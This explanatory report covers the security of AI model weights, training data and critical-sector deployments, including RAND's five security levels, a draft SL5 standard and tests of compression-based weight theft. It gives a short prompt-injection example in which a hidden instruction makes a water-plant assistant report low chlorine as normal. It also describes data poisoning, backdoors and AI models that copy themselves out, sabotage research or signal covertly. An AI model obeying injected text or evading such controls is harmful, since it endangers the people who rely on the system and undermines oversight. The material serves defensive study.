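# Securing AI systems from model weights and training data to use in critical sectors

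## What has to be protected and what counts as evidence of security

AI security is the protection of AI systems against theft, tampering and disruption. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because AI systems run on servers and networks that intruders can break into. The rest concerns things that other software doesn't have, chiefly the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which encode what it can do. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers also have to protect their training data and know-how. After release, security also becomes a problem for the other organisations that build the model into products and install them in critical sectors. These sectors provide services whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as energy, water, health and finance.

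### From collected text to a water plant

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, matches safeguards to each phase of a system's life. Its chapter *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. A gap in any phase can undermine the whole system, so it helps to follow a single model through all four.

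Suppose a developer trains a large language model, which reads and writes text. A software vendor builds a control-room assistant on it, and a water utility buys the assistant so that operators can ask about pumps, pressures and chemical doses. This scenario is plausible. Water Canada's *It's a People Project* (2026) covers two publications from that year, a global study of generative AI in water and an adoption framework for the industry. Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* describes one vendor's work on connecting plant data to AI-assisted decisions.

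The developer starts by collecting text, and the asset at this stage is the dataset. Anyone who can publish a web page or sell a data collection can try data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model across the board from poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs. It also describes the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker usually plants the pattern in the training data and later gets the trigger into something the finished model reads, and may never have to break into the system to influence it.

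Training gives the developer more to protect from theft: intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through), training code, and what Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Rival companies and foreign states want these, and they can recruit or trick an employee instead of hacking a server. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that some of the field's most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen insight is worth less to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it, though such a thief can still sell it. A saboteur at this stage might alter the weights or the training code directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

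During testing, the developer has a working model for weeks or months that nobody outside can use, and some models never get past this stage. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its top model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone who steals such a model gains a capability that is not for sale. Thieves could also use stolen test environments and results to learn which weaknesses the developer has found and perhaps not yet fixed. The attacker may also be an AI system rather than an outsider. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks research on AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on among the most cost-effective projects in the field. Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without permission, whether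 a person or a model does it.

Release puts the weights on servers that answer requests from the internet. Thieves still want the weights, but a competitor can now gain something without them, by using the same access as paying customers to send a great many questions and then training another model on the answers. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, so distillation is an attack only when it is done without permission.

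Finally, the utility's assistant works with operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote the main guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It places AI that advises operators at the supervisory level of a plant, above the controllers that regulate a single process. The assets include the advice that operators act on, as well as network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic, which stay valuable to an attacker for years. Extortionists, hostile states and disgruntled contractors all have reasons to interfere. *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), from WaterISAC,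 the water sector's information-sharing centre, includes an analyst's warning that attackers increasingly target OT.

Prompt injection is the route into a system that is specific to AI. An attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a contractor's maintenance report could contain an instruction, invisible on the printed page, to describe a low chlorine reading as normal.

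### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort these harms by the security property the victim loses. NIST defines these properties, and CISA and its partners apply the definitions to industrial plants.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or obtain something. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, even though the developer's copy works exactly as before. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed something. Poisoning a dataset breaches its integrity. The developer can still train on it, but the resulting model does something the developer did not intend. Availability means timely and reliable access, which is lost when the control-room assistant stops answering during a burst main.

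In the third case, the cause may be an attacker who floods the assistant with requests that take heavy computation, or it may be a broken network link. Either way, the harm depends on what the operators do next. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they call for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. This fallback gives the utility resilience, the ability to keep a service running, or restore it quickly, when a component fails or is attacked. Without a fallback, a software outage can threaten physical safety, which the agencies define separately from security.

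Indirect prompt injection, in which instructions arrive in a document or web page rather than from the user, can compromise all three properties. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity and privacy (their field's usual word for confidentiality). A hidden instruction can make the assistant stall, give false advice or disclose a network diagram. So a vendor who reports a defence "against prompt injection" has not said which of these it prevents.

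### Why weights are a special case

RAND (2024), a study of the theft of model weights, gave two reasons for focusing on them. The first is that weights are the end product of computing power, data and algorithmic work, all of which anyone wanting to reproduce them would have to assemble again. Someone who copies them needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may itself reveal. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are long out of date, but they still illustrate the gap between the two costs. At that rate, the cost of the one training run would have paid for more than 11 trillion words of output.

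All of this is stored in a file that an intruder can copy. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half of his working time "thinking about protecting that one file". Copying leaves the original untouched, so the owner may never learn of the theft, as the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out. An owner who does learn of it can't disable the stolen copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card, and withdrawing the model from sale doesn't affect that copy. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits and retrain it at will.

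RAND's second reason is that weights have features that help the defender. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available when their developers build them, take up terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than that of a short document. Few people need to read the full weights, whereas many engineers need to know the architecture and can leave with that knowledge in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also contrast weights with insights, noting that weights sit in known places and that a developer can keep them off laptops altogether. Commercial use makes defence harder, because customers expect answers at any hour and the developer cannot simply disconnect the servers.

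Once a developer publishes the weights, guarding individual copies has no value, as RAND noted. Integrity still matters, because a utility that downloads the weights needs to know that they are the ones the developer released.

### Why data and applications need other protections

Secure storage protects training data much less than it protects model weights. Developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so an attacker can often read it lawfully and may be able to alter it before the developer collects it. Developers therefore need provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. Tampering can also go unnoticed for a long time, because poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Confidential data, such as patient records or a plant's flow readings, can also leak through the model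 itself, which can retain parts of its training data and reveal them in its answers even while the stored dataset remains encrypted.

Data remains a security concern after training. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift as risks at the operating stage. Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs as real conditions move away from the training data. It can happen without an attacker, but to operators it may look much like tampering. The Atlantic Council (2025) worries that policymakers focus on one component at a time, training data around 2017 and weights now, and write lopsided policy as a result.

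In the water plant example, the utility is at risk but controls neither the model's weights nor its training data. An attacker does not need access to either, since getting a text in front of the assistant may be enough. What an attack can achieve depends on how the vendor and the utility have connected the assistant to other systems. An assistant that only answers questions can mislead an operator, but one authorized to change a pump's settings can do damage while the operator is looking elsewhere. The developer cannot determine this in advance because it does not know what its customers will connect. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, wants water operators trained to question model outputs. A plant that relies on them to do so has to test the operators along with the software.

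### What a security claim has to contain

A checkable security claim specifies an asset, what must not happen to it, an attacker, a period and the conditions under which the claim holds. For example, the developer might claim that during 2027 a criminal group with no inside help cannot copy this model's weights, provided that the developer stores them only on its own servers and keeps the current access rules.

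A claim that an AI system is secure needs to specify the asset, the attacker, the period and the conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their framework on the first two, asking what it takes to "secure insight X against an adversary with capability level Y". RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The period matters because attackers improve. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers adopt many AI defences because they seem to work, without mathematical proof, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. The conditions include the system's version and set-up and what the attacker knows. A defence may stop someone who can only send the system questions but fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

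A developer who says "the model is secure" may mean that criminals cannot get the weights, while the utility's manager may hear that the assistant will not obey a malicious email. A year of tests on the developer's servers would not show whether the assistant obeys such an email. No break-in would clearly disprove the claim either, because whoever made it could say they meant something else. The manager would do better to ask for two narrower claims. The first is that an outsider who can send documents to the current version, but cannot log in, will not get the network diagrams out of it. The second, about resilience, is that the staff can keep the water within its legal limits for three days with the assistant switched off for any reason.

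### Six kinds of evidence

Assurance is evidence, checked by someone entitled to judge it, that a system meets such a claim. Very different activities can produce this evidence, and the best one depends on the claim.

- In a threat analysis, experts list the ways in and judge which attackers could use each. This reaches attacks that nobody has tried yet or that states keep secret. The product is still opinion: the feasibility scores in RAND's study of weights are rounded averages of expert views, and most of the experts commented on a minority of the attacks.
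- A laboratory test lets researchers change one thing at a time, and others can repeat it. It covers only the attacks they thought of, on a set-up that may be simpler than anything in use.
- A case report describes an attack that worked on a real target. Victims have to notice before they can report, and some prefer not to, so a short list of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare.
- Disclosures and audits draw on facts that outsiders cannot see. The trouble is interest. A developer chooses what to publish, and auditors may depend on the companies they assess. Gekker and colleagues are open about a related problem: several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security audits and attack testing to AI laboratories, and their paper recommends more of both.
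- A sector test puts the whole application in front of realistic equipment, procedures and staff, which is the only way to find out whether the fallback works. It is expensive, nobody wants to attack a live water plant, and results from one plant may not carry over to the next.
- Field monitoring follows a system in daily use, with its real users and real drift. It records what the operator chose to log, and an attack that looks like normal traffic leaves nothing to count.

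## Threat analyses of stolen model weights and the five security levels

Discussions of model weight theft usually use terms from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. By then, AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied a model's capabilities to the security it needed, but the policies did not yet list concrete measures, and two security teams could mean very different things by "safe from criminals". The study defines five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), assesses which methods of theft each class could carry out, and lists defences against each class. It then sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop the class of attacker with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers.

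### How RAND built the scale

The study lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation and prompts that make a server run the attacker's code. The next three are supply-chain attacks, human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate) and physical intrusion, up to and including a military takeover. The last is hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as picking up a computer's faint electromagnetic signals. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because a thief of weights is less likely to need them.

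A method made the list if the researchers found evidence of a real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that remain secret. The vast majority have been used in real cases, some of them mundane. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

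Experts then scored each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed when the most capable members of the class run it against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Success means progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away, so the score is not the probability of theft. RAND adds that the chance of somebody succeeding grows with the number of attempts. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They circulated draft scores for comment and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. They overruled anyone who called a method infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

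A defence against a particular method usually first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Eight methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher only for the state-level classes, so a company that worries about criminals and its own staff, but not about states, can leave those methods aside.

The levels depend on the experts' scores, so disagreement among the experts makes them less reliable. The experts gave similar answers about conventional hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed more about what states can do, especially about side-channel attacks (which extract secrets from a machine's emissions, timing or power use) and ready access to large stocks of unknown software flaws. On AI-specific attacks, most agreed only that nobody could be confident. The scale therefore becomes less reliable towards the highest levels, which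 developers with the most to lose would use.

### What each level adds

The resource figures in the table, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them, are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of one operation | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs, commercial security tools |
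| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Tight limits on who reaches the weights, copy-resistant interfaces, insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated weight storage, safeguards built into hardware, staff experienced against intelligence agencies |
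| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, suppliers in-house or extremely reliable |

SL1 and SL2 are good corporate practice, and the experts broadly agreed on what belongs in them. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is based on the assumption that someone is already inside or has access unknown to the security team. The developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who remain work through a restricted program that makes copying difficult. From SL3 upwards, the developer also needs independent layers of defence so that one broken control does not expose the weights. The benchmark is two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

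At SL4 the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The required measures include confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip works on it, and hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them an extremely useful barrier that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought them useless and disruptive. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure until that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

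RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It also defines SL5 more loosely than the first four levels. A system at those levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system meets the SL5 definition if someone could plausibly claim that it can.

Each security level is defined by an outcome, such as stopping a crime syndicate, but its benchmark is a list of measures. A company can demonstrate that it has the measures, but whether they produce the outcome is a matter of expert opinion. The experts disagreed widely about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company's claim to be at SL3 can therefore mean either that it has the listed measures or that a crime syndicate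 would fail, and the first is much easier to show.

The security measures listed for each level have not been tested against observed thefts to see whether they stop the attackers they are meant to stop. A direct test would need many companies at known levels, a record of who attacked them, and a way to learn about successful attacks. RAND has no such data, and known cases can't supply it because most sophisticated intruders go unnoticed for years. Many of the study's national security experts also said that the vast majority of operations they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. Developers can hire attackers to test the lower levels, but an equivalent test of SL5 would mean paying a thousand experts for years.

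### A draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements that can guide what a company builds and buys. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders said the group had about 40 people; by March 2026 the technical side alone had 100. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only the work a company must start years in advance, mainly on buildings, chips and vetting programmes.

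The draft takes its assumed attacker almost word for word from OC5, the equivalent of about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The assumed defender is more unusual, a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage more of a model's value comes from work inside the company than from customers, so it is reasonable to take the model off the internet altogether. This avoids a problem that RAND had left open, since RAND did not believe that existing products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft covers development, training and internal use on a network with no public-facing parts, so it does not help a company that wants SL5 protection for a model it also sells.

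#### Network and code

The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, but it can join several sites over encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which are isolated and hold only the weights and the systems that must read them, such as those for training and running the model. Each enclave stays within one facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media.

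Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs inside an enclave. The signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since. Researchers cannot develop code interactively in an enclave and do their quick experiments in the outer network instead. AI models also run experiments there, in confined environments with few privileges. The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

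#### People and buildings

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and candidates for the top two levels also go through verified interviews, as do their referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level must report foreign contacts, those at the next level must give notice of travel, and the custodians at the top level accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

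Only those custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, including at least one custodian. Thiergart and colleagues explain that a private company's background checks may miss a sophisticated adversary, so no single person should be able to do serious damage. The buildings follow the rules for US intelligence facilities, with no wireless devices, almost no windows, and shielding against electromagnetic leaks. The shielding is needed partly because an advanced model might send a covert message by varying its hardware's emissions.

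#### Demands on chip makers

AI chips in an enclave must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer they are plugged into. Each chip needs a built-in identity that it can prove to others, and it must be able to block the host from its memory. It must also encrypt its traffic with other chips, resist physical tampering and reject unsigned code. Commercial chips do not meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory, and commercial suppliers do not promise protection against physical attack. A company cannot add these features after a chip is made, so it has to press manufacturers to include them before the design is final.

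Signing code is not sufficient either, because an attacker who controls the host might combine individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. The draft mentions two possible remedies: a chip that accepts only approved sequences, and larger blocks of code verified as a whole. It lists the feasibility of both as unknown.

#### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues single out three uncertainties. They do not know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether any screening can reliably find attacks hidden in the outside data that developers must bring in. They call the best current screening methods insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They also do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. If the links are not safe and bulk transfers must go by physical media, a company may be unable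 to train one model across several sites.

An appendix adds other practical doubts, such as whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois will prevent some of the staff monitoring. The company's own security chief would certify that a building meets the rules, and the drafters ask how much assurance that provides.

The draft is useful for planning, since a company that waits for certainty will not have the chips or buildings it needs. It is weak evidence that SL5 works, because a company could meet every requirement and still lose its weights to a spy the background check missed.

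### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scheme to algorithmic insights in July 2026. They keep the nine categories and the five attacker classes but count 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones are drawing out secrets in conversation, knowledge that former employees take with them, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what its developer knows. Most of these are possible because people can say an insight aloud or show it on a screen.

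Keeping weights off laptops removes a whole group of attacks, but no equally simple rule exists for a training technique spread across code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories. A cap on outgoing data can't stop the theft of a technique that can be described in a sentence, and the researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The effects of the theft may also last longer than those of stolen weights, because the thief can use the technique to improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

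The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) supplement the levels for weights, and a company may reasonably aim higher for one asset than for the other. The main tool is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds named compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, and the company starts to control its employees' foreign travel, social media posts and places of work. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights, bars anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments, and may require living quarters on site. Such rules are especially awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

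The lower security levels seem to offer more protection for the effort than the higher ones. The experts rated some attack methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and going through former employees. These methods succeed because the defender made a mistake, and a company can fix many such mistakes without reorganising its research.

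This evidence is again expert judgement, from a smaller group than in 2024. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They answered yes or no on whether each method was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals into a five-point scale. Their views differed partly by profession. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. A different mix of participants might have produced different levels.

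The agreement between the three documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent assessments of what a state can do. Both later documents take their attacker classes from RAND's 2024 study. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley, who co-wrote that study, also worked on the insights study, and Thiergart and colleagues thank several of the company security leaders thanked in the 2024 study. Sharing experts may well have made the documents more consistent with one another.

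### The NIST draft on data centres

The US government's contribution is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published the first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for NIST in July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. They start from NIST's guidance for scientific supercomputers and ask how an AI data centre differs. They divide its computing environment into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage, and describe the threats and some possible remedies.

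The paper also covers threats other than theft. Faulty chips can return wrong results without warning, which may corrupt a training run. Each server has a small management processor that runs independently of the main operating system, so an intruder who controls it can keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled. When customers share hardware, one may find remnants of another's data in memory that the operator did not clear. The paper describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where the customer wants to keep its data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from either. It suggests logging requests and responses, continuously checking every user and device, using confidential computing, and requiring human approval for critical actions.

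Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project. They describe supply-chain and insider threats, but comprehensive protection against them is outside the draft's scope. Physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence make up 15 of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list, so an operator who followed the draft completely would still need other guidance for those 15. The draft also has no attacker classes or security levels, so an operator cannot use it to work out whether a set of measures would stop a criminal gang or a state.

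The SL5 draft's plans are far from current practice. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in near real time. Under the draft, weight enclaves at those sites could not have a direct network connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which the sites synchronise training once a day by physical media.

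### The dispute over cost and worth

Brundage wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. His "security doomers" believe that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers their view sympathetically before disagreeing with it.

Past attacks support their view. Iran took great care to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it, in an operation that reportedly cost around $1 billion. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Brundage replies that some things do stay protected, even things in constant use. His examples include nuclear weapons and the small set of private keys that secure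 internet connections depend on. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief. He thinks weights are suited to the same treatment because of their size and the small number of people who need to handle them directly, which are the two reasons RAND also gave. The defender also doesn't have to be invulnerable, as long as stealing a model is much more expensive than building one.

The comparison with keys is encouraging but incomplete. A key is tiny, and its owner can lock it inside a purpose-built device that uses it without revealing it, whereas a large model has to run across many chips at high speed. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI because SL5 would need one and none existed.

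*Implications of the AI security gap*, written in a personal capacity by an employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how strict security slows researchers down. They wait for permission to run experiments, cannot take much data out of the secure network, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. Safety research could suffer more than other work, since much of it consists of probing the most capable model available, which is also the one with the tightest access. Replacing public software with a company's own tools might even weaken security, because fewer people will have used those tools and found their flaws.

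Competition makes this worse. In early 2025 Brundage thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so a company could not accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. It also could not insist on government clearances when so many of its key people are not US citizens. The halving is his illustration, though, and neither he nor the Apollo researcher has measured how much any particular control slows a laboratory down. This is a serious gap, which a company could partly fill by putting one team behind stricter controls and comparing its output before and after.

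Most advocates of strong security accept that it is expensive but disagree about who should pay for it and which models need it. Brundage would reserve the strictest security for a few systems and share the development costs, with public money for confidential computing and openly published designs for secure access. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level. The Apollo researcher thinks slower research is a minor drawback for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm.

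Another objection is that security would achieve little even if it worked. If a model that anyone can download is only months behind the best one, a thief gains only those months. Brundage responds to a version of this argument that was popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free reasoning model that resembled OpenAI's o1 and was supposedly built for a few million dollars. He thinks the true cost was far higher. His main reply is that some weights will be worth guarding whatever happens to the rest, because they cost billions to produce or were trained on sensitive data, and that companies need to have the technology ready to protect them.

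How much a few months matter depends on the thief. A business rival gains little by stealing a model that free alternatives will soon match. Somebody planning a biological attack may need only a short period in which defenders are unprepared. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, points out that detection and countermeasures against biological threats take longer to scale up. Published comparisons can also understate the lead, because they leave out models that a company keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. The objection is a good reason not to pay for SL5 security on ordinary commercial models, but it is a much weaker argument against protecting a model that has dangerous abilities or is speeding up its developer's research.

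Secrecy would do little to prevent sabotage. A developer can restrict what leaves an enclave, but training requires bringing in large amounts of outside data. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that once a company is reasonably well defended, sabotaging a model would be far easier for an enemy than stealing it, for instance by poisoning the data used to train a second model that monitors the first. The SL5 drafters' doubts about screening data support this argument.

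Defences that would not stop the most capable states can still be worth having. The Apollo researcher argues that a government that steals a powerful model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists, so reducing the number of groups able to steal the model helps even if the number never reaches zero. This is probably the strongest argument for moving from SL2 to SL3 or SL4 now, since it holds whether or not SL5 is achievable. However, it depends on the state guarding its copy well, because others could steal the weights from that state, and the original developer has no say in how it protects them.

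## Laboratory tests of protections for stored and running weights

RAND's experts disagree about hardware caps on outgoing data, and arithmetic resolves part of that disagreement. Researchers have tested several other protections in the laboratory. Some protect weights stored on a disk, and others protect running weights, which are in an accelerator's memory while the model answers requests. Running weights are harder to protect because the chip has to be able to read them.

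### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the rate at which data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying the model takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A slow theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the defender has a 1% chance of catching the thief on any given day, the thief's chance of copying for 185 days without being caught is about 16% (0.99^185).

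Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, apply the same reasoning to a public chatbot with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assume a thief who has already broken into the server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to as many as 200,000 accounts the thief controls. Their estimates imply that the theft would take more than 16 years if the answers are all text, about four months if each account also receives one image a day, and six days with half an hour of audio as well. Adding pictures and speech to a product therefore makes the model's weights easier to smuggle out.

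A bandwidth cap is practical only if legitimate traffic fits under it. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, so one megabit per second could carry the answers for about 360,000 users. A service with 100 million users would need about 278 megabits per second. A thief who took over that connection could copy the trillion-parameter model in 16 hours. Tight caps suit a model that only the developer's staff use, and the SL5 draft's bandwidth limit on weight enclaves is meant for this case.

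### Smaller weights and three defences

In January 2026 Brown and colleagues reported that a thief can make weights far smaller than they are in the usual formats. On a small model, the weights could be made 16 times smaller with little loss. At that compression, stealing the trillion-parameter model at one megabit per second would take about 12 days instead of 185. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of staying unseen would rise from 16% to 89%. To return it to 16%, the defender would have to cut the cap by a factor of 16 or raise the daily chance of detection to about 15%.

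The factor of 16 is not a safe estimate for a frontier model. The small model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, lost 1.6 percentage points on a general-knowledge exam when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, a reduction of about 14 times. A model with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers restored on a much smaller training budget, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same exam at about 1.5 bits per parameter. They saw signs that larger models might shrink further, but they did not test how well those shrunken models worked. Even much less compression would still help a thief. Companies already run models at a quarter of their original size to save money, and a thief who compressed the weights only that much would need 46 days and have a 63% chance of going undetected.

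Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. The first, extra training to make the weights harder to shrink, made the theft take 3–10% longer, or at most about one more day in the 12-day example.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. The researchers found a way to put the pieces back into a standard form with little computation, and recovered useful performance from one layer of a model. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow attackers down, but those who know about it can undo at least part of it.

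Forensic watermarks did best. The owner hides a short message in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use, which takes about a tenth of a second per layer. The researchers could still read the message without error after retraining a marked model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. They also used one billion tokens to restore a shrunken model, far more than in the watermark test, so the watermark has not been tested against the theft described in the same paper. Even a perfect watermark would not stop anyone from copying the weights. It helps an owner who later obtains a suspicious copy, which is unlikely if a state keeps the stolen model in a secret laboratory.

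### How confidential computing works

Encrypting weights on a disk doesn't protect them while a chip is using them. Confidential computing tries to do so by creating a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. A developer could then run its model in a rented data centre without giving the data centre's operator access to the weights.

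Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's version, and Intel's follows the same plan:

1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer builds a secret into the chip at the factory. A small separate processor on the chip uses the secret to derive keys that the machine's ordinary software cannot read.
2. **Attestation.** When a protected program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing the fingerprint. The owner of the weights checks the report from a distance. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, this can include checking that the signature leads back to a genuine Intel processor, that the protective components are at the required version and that the fingerprint is the expected one.
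3. **Release of keys.** If the report passes, the owner sends the key that unlocks the weights. An accelerator has to pass a check of its own before it takes part.
4. **Decryption inside the chip.** The weights cross the machine in encrypted form, and the processor or accelerator decrypts them internally.

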